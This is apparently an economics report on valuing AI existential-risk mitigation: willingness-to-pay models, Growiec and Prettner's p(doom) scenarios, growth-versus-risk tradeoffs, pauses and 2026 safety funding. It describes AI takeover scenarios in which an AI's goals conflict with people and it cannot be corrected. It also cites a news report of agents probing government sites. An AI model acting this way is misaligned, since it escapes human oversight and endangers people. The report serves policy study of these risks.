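Jones's valuation of a single future generation implies a much larger sum. Removing the half of a 1% risk that can be mitigated would be worth about $68,000 to each living American for the sake of future people alone, or $6,800 a year for ten years (own calculation). Few people have ever been asked for that much, and the value of a statistical life does not show that they would pay it, because it measures what people pay to protect themselves.

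## Permanent sacrifices of consumption to remove the risk

Jones's agent pays for safety for only ten years. Other economists calculate the largest fraction w of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. Giving up w leaves people exactly as well off as keeping all their consumption and living with the risk.

### The indifference condition

Written out, the condition is

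Σ βᵗ · u((1 − w)cₜ) = Σ βᵗ · Sₜ · u(cₜ)

where both sums run over all future years. On the left, people pay and certainly survive. On the right, they pay nothing, and Sₜ is the probability that humanity still exists in year t. Death counts as zero well-being, as in Jones's model.

Take the utility formula from the first section with θ = 2 and ū = 7, so that a year of life at today's standard yields 6 units of well-being. Suppose consumption never grows and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies at once. Every year then looks the same, the discount factor drops out, and the condition becomes

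7 − 1/(1 − w) = 0.99 × 6 = 5.94

so 1/(1 − w) is 1.06 and w is 5.7%. For a 10% risk, the same steps give 37.5%, which is less than ten times as much because of diminishing marginal utility. If people paid for only ten years, removing the 1% risk would be worth 18.8% of consumption a year, at a discount rate of 3% (own calculations). A permanent share therefore looks small next to a temporary one that costs people just as much well-being.

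### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, apply this measure to disasters such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. They define willingness to pay as the largest fraction of consumption that society would sacrifice "now and forever". In their model, each type of catastrophe can strike more than once, at random times, and each strike permanently lowers consumption by a random fraction. They treat the cost of prevention as a permanent tax on consumption, so costs and benefits are in the same unit.

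One of their examples is a "mega-virus" that arrives once in 50 years on average and lowers consumption by a sixth. With θ = 2, removing it would be worth 12.5% of consumption if it were the only danger (own calculation from their formula). When six other catastrophes are also possible, removing it is worth 15.9%, because the others are likely to leave people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from losing a further sixth of their consumption.

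The amounts for different catastrophes cannot simply be added together. Martin and Pindyck show this with two disasters that will each halve consumption at a future date. Averting either one is worth 40% of consumption, but averting both is worth 60% rather than 80%, again because of diminishing marginal utility. For their seven catastrophes, the separate amounts sum to 46% (own addition), while removing all seven is worth 34%.

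A project can therefore pass a cost-benefit test on its own and still be a mistake. With θ = 2, Martin and Pindyck would avert five of the seven catastrophes and leave out climate change and earthquakes, although preventing either is worth slightly more than its assumed cost. They call these numbers rough, and several are guesses. AI is not on their list, but the same reasoning applies to it. In the example above, removing one 10% extinction risk is worth 37.5% of consumption, and removing two independent ones is worth 53% (own calculation). A government that already spends heavily on preventing pandemics should be somewhat less willing to pay for AI safety, and vice versa. With θ = 1, each project in their model can be judged on its own.

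Martin and Pindyck account for deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they put at three to ten times lifetime consumption. With a VSL of six times lifetime consumption, they find that avoiding a given chance of death is worth at least as much as avoiding a loss of consumption five times as large, so a virus that kills 2% of the population counts as a loss of at least 10% of consumption. Their follow-up paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021), puts the value of avoiding major pandemics at 10% or more of annual consumption. Part of that value comes from avoiding the economic slump that might accompany a pandemic.

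The fivefold conversion cannot be used for extinction, because it already equates the death of 20% of the population with the loss of all consumption. Setting consumption to zero doesn't work either. With θ above 1, the paper's utility formula then falls without limit, which implies that people would give up everything to avoid the slightest chance of extinction (own reasoning). To value avoiding extinction, the formula needs a constant like Jones's ū.

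### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply the idea of a permanent sacrifice of consumption to AI risk. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The April 2026 version, revised after peer review, is about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, and if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may come to conflict with it later, and p₄ is the probability that the AI cannot then be corrected. The probability of catastrophe is

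p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people, or it might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed. The AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on it. Some of these outcomes leave survivors without power over their future, but the calculations count every catastrophe as extinction.

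Only a takeover that goes well leads to what they call cornucopia, in which the economy grows by perhaps 20–30% a year. They assume that without a takeover, slow human decisions would hold the economy back.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Probability of cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 0% |
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 0.9% |
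| 20% for Alignment or Control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 3.0% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6.3% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| Unfriendly AI Is Never Built | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

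*Scenario names (the last one reworded) and probabilities from Growiec and Prettner; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence. The last column is an own calculation.*

They picked the four probabilities so that the totals roughly match estimates that well-known people have given publicly, and they warn readers not to attribute the separate steps to those people. As far as they know, no one has asked experts about the steps. The last column shows why the steps matter. Three of the scenarios have a p(doom) between 15% and 20%, but their chance of cornucopia ranges from 6% to 65%.

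### When the planner would build the technology

Growiec and Prettner first ask whether a planner who maximises everyone's welfare would want transformative AI. In their baseline, θ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger came immediately, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's table and discussion both give 0.28%, though one passage has 0.0028%.) If the risk at the takeover were 0.003%, the planner would accept a second risk, 50 years later, of up to 1.2%. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the technology.

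These limits change greatly with θ. The planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45% at θ = 1, but only about one in 87,000 at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner attribute this to well-being having an upper limit when θ is above 1, but most of the change between θ = 1 and θ = 2 has another cause.

### The value of being alive

Their utility function is u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), which is zero when C = 1. They interpret this level of consumption as the minimum for subsistence, and they also give death a value of zero. The results therefore depend on the ratio of today's consumption to this minimum. The published tables imply a ratio of about 47,000 (own calculation). For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year.

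With θ = 1, this choice is fairly harmless, because it makes a year of life worth 10.8 years of consumption, compared with the six that Hall and colleagues use. With θ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 432 years of consumption. For an American with forty years left to live, the VSL would then be almost $1 billion, about a hundred times the value that US departments use. With θ = 2, the VSL would be about $100 billion.

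The table compares the paper's results with the same model's results when a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every θ.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of consumption one year of life is worth, in the paper | 10.8 | 432 | 47,000 |
| Highest immediate risk the planner accepts, in the paper | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| The same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |
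| Consumption given up for ever to remove a 1% immediate risk, with the paper's formula | 18.7% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| The same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption | 14.8% | 34% | 43% |

*Discount rate 3%, growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without. The second row is from Growiec and Prettner; the others are own calculations.*

A higher θ still makes people more cautious, but much less than in the paper. The baseline planner rejects any immediate risk above 0.28%, but would accept up to 16% if a year of life had the value economists usually give it. Setting the subsistence minimum at a hundredth of today's consumption would by itself raise the limit to 6% (own calculation). The conclusion that the technology must be almost completely safe therefore depends at least as much on the near-zero minimum as on risk aversion.

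### The price of removing the risk

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development and ask what safety would be worth. They compare a world with a risky AI to one in which cornucopia is certain but people give up a fraction of their consumption every year. They calculate this fraction only for θ = 1, because with a higher θ the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. Their value of life is also closest to the usual one when θ = 1.

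| Danger removed | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92.0% | 27.0% |
| 10% risk at once | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| 10% risk at once, then 10% after 50 years | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 85.2% |
| 1% risk at once, then 1% after 50 years | 95.8% | 52.4% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
| Very small yearly risk that never ends | 77.8% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

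*Share of consumption given up every year for ever, with θ = 1 and growth of 30%. Growiec and Prettner print the share that people keep, which is 100% minus these figures. The second risk in a row applies only if people survive the first.*

The fourth row is the source of their claim that even a small risk justifies giving up at least 10% of consumption each year. Their lowest figure for this danger is 12.1%, with growth and the discount rate both at 5%. The two risks total about 2%, but the claim also holds for the immediate 1% risk alone. Removing that risk is worth at least 11.1% of consumption across their full range of growth and discount rates (own calculation).

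They also apply the claim to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts p(doom) below 0.01%, but it does not hold for him. The 2% is the risk once an AI has taken over. In the scenario they match to LeCun, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance, so the total risk is 0.01%. At that risk, with the same 3% discount rate and 30% growth, people would give up about 0.14% of consumption (own calculation).

Faster growth raises the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk, because people have a richer future to lose. At a 3% discount rate, the share in the fourth row rises from 14.5% with 5% growth to 28.7% with 40% growth. A higher discount rate lowers the share, especially when the danger is distant. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% cuts the share worth giving up to avoid certain extinction in 100 years from 92% to 27%, but barely changes the share for an immediate 10% risk.

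At a very low discount rate, removing even a tiny risk is worth most of people's consumption. Growiec and Prettner describe the risk in the last row as at most one in a million a year, though their figures match one in 100,000 (own calculation). At a discount rate of 0.2%, removing it is worth 78% of consumption. One objection to such results, known as Pascal's mugging, is that an argument from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes could justify almost any demand. Growiec (2024) discusses this objection in *Existential risk from transformative AI* and also asks whether spending on existential risk is fair to people who are poor today. The fairness question applies directly to a permanent sacrifice, because the people who give up consumption first would be far poorer than those who do so later.

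The discount rate may depend on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that people who care about their descendants can partly offset their own deaths by having children, but nothing offsets extinction. In a family line of constant size, births and deaths cancel out, leaving only the yearly probability of extinction in the discount rate. They conclude that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

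Background dangers that the money cannot remove lower the value of AI safety if they kill everyone and raise it if they only make people poorer, as Martin and Pindyck found. In the example without growth, where the discount rate is 3% and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, removing an extinction risk of 0.1% a year is worth 16% of consumption for ever. If people also face an unavoidable extinction risk of 2% a year from other causes, removing the first risk is worth only 10.5%, because the future they would be protecting is shorter. If the money instead removes a risk of 0.2% a year and there is no other risk, the figure rises to 27% (own calculations).

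### Why the figure is not a second estimate of Jones's share

In the fourth row, at Growiec and Prettner's preferred discount rate and 30% growth, people give up 24.9% of consumption. That is about 17% of American GDP if we convert it the way they convert another of their results. It is close to Jones's optimal share of 15.8% only by coincidence.

The 24.9% is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk. Growiec and Prettner do not model how spending affects the risk, so their answer would be the same whether a cheap fix existed or no amount of research could help. Jones's optimal share depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and spending that share would still leave two-thirds of the risk in place. The 24.9% is more comparable to the 5–10% of income a year that Jones thinks people would pay to eliminate a 1% risk, which is also a ceiling on spending.

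The payments also run over different years. Jones's agent pays before the danger arrives. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, people start paying at the moment of the takeover and continue forever, out of consumption that grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, they would be about 400 times as rich as today, or about 300 times as rich after giving up a quarter of their consumption. But payments that start at the takeover cannot fund research that has to succeed before it. If people had to pay in the ten years before the takeover instead, they would be willing to give up as much as 56% of their consumption each year for the same protection (own calculations).

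Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". To show this, they would also need to identify a project that costs less than the risk reduction is worth. Martin and Pindyck make this comparison by setting a cost beside each benefit. At θ = 1, with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a programme that permanently took 1% of consumption would be worthwhile if it lowered the immediate risk of extinction by more than about 0.05 percentage points (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner do not estimate whether any programme could do that.

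## How growth changes the risk worth taking and the share worth spending

Growiec and Prettner's permanent sacrifice is the same fraction of consumption every year. But as people get richer, they gain less from another dollar and lose more by dying, so the share they want to spend on safety may change. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) works out how this affects an economy over time. Jones applied the idea to spending on AI risk nine years later.

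### The value of life as people get richer

Dividing the well-being from a year of life, u(c), by u′(c) · c gives the value of that year in years of consumption. With the CRRA formula, this is

u(c)/(u′(c) · c) = ū · c^(θ−1) − 1/(θ − 1)

or ū + log c when θ is 1. If today's consumption counts as 1 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, ū is 7 at θ = 2 and 6 at θ = 1. When consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.7 years of consumption at θ = 1, and to 13 at θ = 2. In dollars, a year of life becomes 2.2 times as valuable in the first case and 4.3 times in the second, although income has only doubled (own calculations).

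The first-order condition in Jones's 2025 model contains the same ratio for all of a person's remaining years. The table shows how much spending would be optimal under that model for richer societies facing the same 1% risk, counting the cost of every year of spending.

| Income compared with today | Value of a year of life, θ = 1 | Value of a year of life, θ = 2 | Return on the first dollar, θ = 1 | Return on the first dollar, θ = 2 | Optimal share, θ = 2 |
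|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | $0.42 | $0.42 | 0% |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 13 | $0.47 | $0.92 | 0% |
| 3 times | 7.1 | 20 | $0.50 | $1.41 | 3.8% |
| 5 times | 7.6 | 34 | $0.54 | $2.40 | 9.7% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 69 | $0.59 | $4.87 | 17.3% |

*Own calculations. The value of a year of life is in years of consumption. The cost of safety is assumed to rise with income, as it would if most of the money paid researchers' salaries.*

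Spending becomes worthwhile once people are about 2.2 times as rich as today if θ = 2, or about 3,600 times as rich if θ = 1. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, reaching the lower figure takes 39 years, but the danger in Jones's baseline comes after ten years (own calculations). People may therefore face the danger before they are rich enough to want to pay for safety.

The effect of growth also depends on who gets richer. In the table, the people who pay for safety are richer themselves, so giving up the money barely lowers their well-being. If only the survivors are richer, the effect is limited at θ = 2, because a year's well-being can rise from 6 to at most 7. The first dollar spent on safety would then return at most 49 cents (own calculation).

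### Whether the share keeps rising

Jones begins *Life and Growth* with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Each generation decides whether to do research, which usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone in that generation. By his approximate condition, research is worthwhile as long as

growth from research > [π/(1 − π)] × value of a period of life

where π is the chance of disaster and the last term is again measured in consumption. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. With θ = 2, people should stop when they are three times as rich as today, and with θ = 1 when they are more than a million times as rich (own calculations). With θ below 1, the value of life never outgrows consumption, and research that is worth the risk once stays worth it.

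That model leaves out research that saves lives. In the main model, which the April 2013 draft, Jones (2013), *Life and Growth*, sets out in full, scientists can work on consumption or on safety, and workers can make either kind of good. The yearly death rate δ falls as people buy more safety goods, by η per cent for each extra 1%. The best division of labour satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life in years of consumption

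where s is the share of workers making safety goods, which is also safety's share of GDP. This has the same form as the condition in the 2025 paper, but here Jones follows it over time.

As the economy grows, the value of life rises, but the death rate falls, so there are fewer deaths left to prevent. θ and η determine which effect is larger. If θ is greater than 1 + η, the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls, and the safety share approaches 100%. If θ is less than 1 + η, the share falls towards zero even though life keeps getting more valuable. The share settles in between only if θ equals 1 + η.

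For health, the evidence mostly favours a rising share. American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, while health spending rose by 4.1% a year after inflation. If the spending caused the whole decline, η is about 0.29, and the share should rise if θ exceeds about 1.3. Jones finds that studies often put θ above 1.5, although some put it below 1. With θ = 2 and both kinds of goods growing by 2% a year, the right-hand side of the condition would grow by about 1.4% a year and double in roughly half a century (own calculation).

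Actual spending has also moved in this direction. In an NBER Reporter article with the same title, Jones (2013) notes that American health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%, while health's share of research and development rose from around 7% to more than 25%. His work with Robert Hall suggests that it could be efficient to spend 33% of GDP on health by 2050. Jones warns that the increase may have other causes, and that much health spending, such as cosmetic surgery, has little to do with saving lives.

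Nobody has estimated η for AI risk. If safety research turned out to be very effective, η could be larger than θ − 1. A richer society would then spend a smaller share of GDP on safety research because little risk would be left, much as in the one-period model.

### Risk that rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, extended Jones's framework from individual deaths to the end of civilization. The yearly risk in his model is

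δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−η)

where C is the total production of consumption goods, H is the total production of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. Early growth raises the risk, because people still value consumption more than safety. Later they are rich enough to change their priorities, and the risk falls. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes it, they "pivot to safety". Economists call such a path, up and then down again, a Kuznets curve. In between lies the "time of perils", when people can destroy themselves but aren't yet willing to spend enough on preventing it.

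A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, calls the equation a vast simplification and the paper's conclusions not very robust. According to *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that consumption drives the risk in the model, while the worst real dangers probably come from technology. If so, consuming less would not make people much safer.

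In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology drive the risk directly, and they believe that this answers Thorstad. With the letters changed to fit the rest of this report, their equation is

δ = δ̄ · A^a · (1 − s)^b

A is the level of technology, which sets the most people could consume, and s is the share of that amount they give up for safety. They can do this by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous methods of production. In the example, a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling A doubles the risk if s stays the same. Giving up 10% of potential consumption lowers the risk by 19% (own calculation).

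Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost none of surviving 10,000 (own calculation). The risk therefore has to keep falling, which in the model happens only if two conditions hold.

One is that b is larger than a. Society can then reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and spending everything it gains from new technology on safety. If b is smaller, technology creates danger faster than people can buy protection, and they can stay safe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

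The other condition is that θ is above 1. Under the best policy, the well-being from 1% more consumption balances the harm from the extra risk, which is proportional to the yearly risk times the value of the future. With θ above 1, the benefit of that extra 1% shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The yearly risk must therefore shrink towards zero too, and it falls fast enough that the sum over all years is finite. With θ = 1, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, so extinction is eventually certain even though the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

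Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the path with θ = 1.5 and growth and discount rates of 2%. Their simulation starts in 1949, and by the present the risk is about 0.1% a year, or about 1% per decade, as in Jones's baseline. The optimal safety share at present is zero, as in Jones's model when every year is charged, and it stays there for about another 25 years. It then climbs to roughly half of potential consumption after a further fifty years and roughly 70% after a hundred (own calculations from their equations). The probability of surviving forever from today is about 65%.

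Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters so that the risk would start to fall around year 100, so these dates are not predictions. In their model, nobody spends anything on safety while the risk is rising, which they call potentially unappealing and attribute to the shape of their risk equation. If the first dollars spent on safety were extremely productive, as with the square-root formula discussed earlier, some spending would be worthwhile from the start and the share could rise alongside the risk, but the long-run path would be the same.

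### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

In this model, faster technological progress makes humanity safer in the long run, even though it makes the next few years more dangerous. Each level of technology carries a risk per year, so its total risk depends on how long humanity stays at that level. If progress is twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level and faces half the total risk along the way.

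Good policy strengthens the effect. When growth is faster, people sooner become rich enough to want a lot of safety, and expecting a better future gives them a reason to spend more on safety even before that future arrives.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. The gain is small because the jump removes only ten years of fairly low risk. Permanent stagnation does far more damage, because people would face today's risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

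The result holds for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which lasts as long as a dangerous technology exists, like the risk from nuclear arsenals. But AI may instead pose a transition risk, which comes from developing something new. In Jones's models of AI, people face the danger once, when they introduce the technology, and introducing it sooner does not reduce the danger. If running several dangerous experiments at the same time is worse than running them one after another, moving faster increases the risk.

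Policy can still make faster progress safer in that case, but only if one safety measure can cover every experiment under way at the same time, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Faster progress then makes safety cheaper per experiment. The assumption is debatable, because it fits testing wastewater for new viruses but not protective equipment, which has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim to have settled the question for transition risk.

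The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In a counterexample from the paper, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival falls from a positive number to zero. Faster progress in AI without faster progress in controlling it would be closer to this case than to the main model. Delaying one dangerous technology while others advance could lower the risk.

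Finally, someone has to choose safety spending well, at least eventually, and no one does in Growiec and Prettner's case of steadily rising risk.

The newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, states the finding more carefully. The rate of technology growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and only growth above this rate forces people to choose between consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, that rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM concludes that pausing only lengthens exposure to danger. This conclusion is too broad, because the theorem is about technology as a whole and a pause on AI would slow one part of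 it.

### Whether richer people will want more safety

All these models assume that growth makes people care more about safety relative to consumption. Trammell doubts that this will continue indefinitely. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, he argues that economists usually hold the link between consumption and well-being fixed, although people keep inventing new things to buy. Nobody in London in 1500 could buy antibiotics or a flight at any price. If new goods keep an extra dollar useful, the value of that dollar falls more slowly than the CRRA formula implies, and the value of life may not grow faster than income and could even fall.

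Estimates disagree on how fast the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. Costa and Kahn found that it rose more than in proportion to income in the United States between 1940 and 1980, roughly twice as fast according to Jones, which fits θ = 2. Viscusi and Aldy, using more recent data, found that it rises only 0.5–0.6% for each 1% of income. At that rate, doubling income would lower the value of a year of life from 6 to about 4.4 years of consumption, instead of raising it to 13 (own calculation, with 0.55%). A richer society would then want to spend a smaller share on safety at any given risk.

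### The risk worth taking for faster growth

Jones also uses the ratio between the value of life and consumption to ask how much risk people should accept in exchange for AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version of his 2024 article, starts with an AI that society can use for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

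Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the yearly risk times the value of a year of life. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth 10%/1%, or ten years of consumption. Starting from 6, this takes very different amounts of growth:

| θ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
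| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

*Results from Jones. The lower figure for θ = 2 in the first section comes from his later slides.*

With θ = 1, how long society should use the AI is also extremely sensitive to the existential risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

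The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people are. With θ = 2, a person with average consumption would accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year for 10% growth, while a person with half as much would accept 4% and one with twice as much only 0.8% (own calculations). People in poor countries might therefore reasonably want faster AI development and less spending on safety than Americans do.

Jones's second model is the one-time choice described in the first section, with growth of 10% a year if society adopts AI and 2% if it doesn't. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with θ close to 1, 4.9% with θ = 2 and 1.9% with θ = 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because well-being cannot exceed ū at those values of θ.

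The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29% with θ = 2 and 26.5% with θ = 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a risk of death directly. Halving the death rate is a very large benefit, though, since it would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

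Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and θ = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer and the lower discount rate gives their extra years much more weight.

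### What a better future adds to mitigation

The benefits that make AI worth a risk also make surviving it more valuable. At the highest acceptable risk, r, a future without AI is as good as a 1 − r chance of a future with it, so the future with AI is 1/(1 − r) times as valuable. If AI arrives whatever society does, as in Jones's 2025 model, its benefits multiply the value of preventing extinction by this factor.

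| θ | Added value of survival, 10% growth | Added value of survival, 10% growth and half the death rate | Return on the first dollar in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 54% | 134% | $0.99 |
| 2 | 5% | 41% | $0.60 |
| 3 | 2% | 36% | $0.58 |

*Own calculations from Jones's acceptable risks. The last column applies the added value to the 2025 baseline with every year charged, where the return is otherwise $0.42.*

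Fast growth by itself therefore adds very little to the case for safety spending if θ is 2 or 3. Medical progress adds more, but not enough to make the first dollar worthwhile at a 1% risk. The added consumption can change that only if θ is near 1. With infinite consumption and no change in death rates, the first dollar would then return about $6 (own calculation). Jones considers that part of the model unappealing, because if θ is 1 or less, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach infinite consumption.

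The added value in the table is approximate. *The A.I. Dilemma* includes the well-being of people born later, while the 2025 baseline includes only the remaining years of people alive today. For a 40-year-old, who is past much of the risk of dying young, a medical breakthrough might be worth more or less than the table implies, depending on when it comes.

### Waiting instead of spending

*The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until further work can no longer lower the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds this option.

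The post first allows for 2% growth when AI is switched off, whereas Jones's simpler model assumes none. People then have less reason to gamble on AI, because they will get richer anyway. With θ close to 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 to 15 years. The total risk over that time falls from about 31% to 14% (own calculation).

The next step is to add a pause before AI is switched on. Each year of waiting lowers the yearly risk of using AI later by about 10% or 20%. Once switched on, AI brings growth of 30% a year. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if θ or the discount rate was low. The post describes two cases, with pauses of 5 and 13 years. The yearly risk would fall from 1% to 0.6% after 5 years and to 0.27% after 13.

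In August 2025, the post's author added a correction. The original code had stopped at solutions that were better than those close by but not the best overall. With the new code, pausing is also worthwhile in cases where the original table showed no pause. The table still contains the old figures, so its conclusion that people with a higher θ would rarely pause is unreliable.

Solving the model as the post describes it confirms that the error matters. With θ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause lasts about 14 years. Society then runs AI for about six years instead of two and a half, and the total extinction risk falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. Well-being over the whole future rises by about 1% (own calculations). Even a six-month pause helps slightly under these assumptions, although the post reports that short pauses do harm in most of its cases.

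A long pause is attractive here because delay reduces welfare only slightly when θ = 2. The loss would be much larger if AI also saved lives, as in the earlier example of deaths caused by delay.

The model also assumes that risk falls over time without any spending on safety. According to the post, a pause would probably reduce risk only if people also invested in safety research. The post suggests future work on a model that optimizes both the length of the pause and the amount of research, which would show whether time can replace money or whether each makes the other more useful. A government that could not get other countries to pause could only spend on research.

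## Observed spending compared with the estimates

The main philanthropic funders and Britain's AI Security Institute are putting about $1.7 billion into AI safety in 2026. Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify, which is nearly 60 times as much. The $1.7 billion excludes safety work inside AI companies and the output people lose when a company delays its AI, each of which could be larger than that total.

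### What counts as mitigation

Alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, clearly counts as mitigation. So do evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves, and security against the theft of powerful models. Biological and cyber defence are harder to classify. Faster detection of new viruses would help against a virus designed with AI, but also against natural ones, and a government might pay for it even without the risk from AI. Counting the whole budget for these defences therefore overstates what people spend because of AI.

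Lashkari makes a similar point about the comparison with Covid-19, noting that the costs of responding to the pandemic were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would involve.

In his Covid-19 comparison, Jones treats lost output as spending. If that is right, delaying AI development also counts, and a company that pauses training a model spends whatever the model would have added to output in the meantime. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After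 Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Converting those weeks into dollars takes several assumptions. Suppose a company's yearly revenue is growing by $50 billion a year and a pause sets it back by two weeks. Until the company catches up, its yearly revenue would be about $1.9 billion lower than without the pause (own hypothetical calculation). The loss to GDP would probably be smaller, because customers can keep using the older model or switch to a competitor. Still, one pause at a large company could cost as much as a year of philanthropic grants. The totals below don't include the cost of pauses.

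### Grants and public budgets in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including the $352 million it committed in August.

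Some of these commitments cover several years. Grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient Giving paid out each of its 2025 and 2026 commitments evenly over two years, it would spend about $680 million in 2026 (own calculation).

*ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives the best overview of the other funders, though its figures are often guesses from public information. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The bulletin doubles the difference to estimate the total for 2026, although the second half may not match the first.

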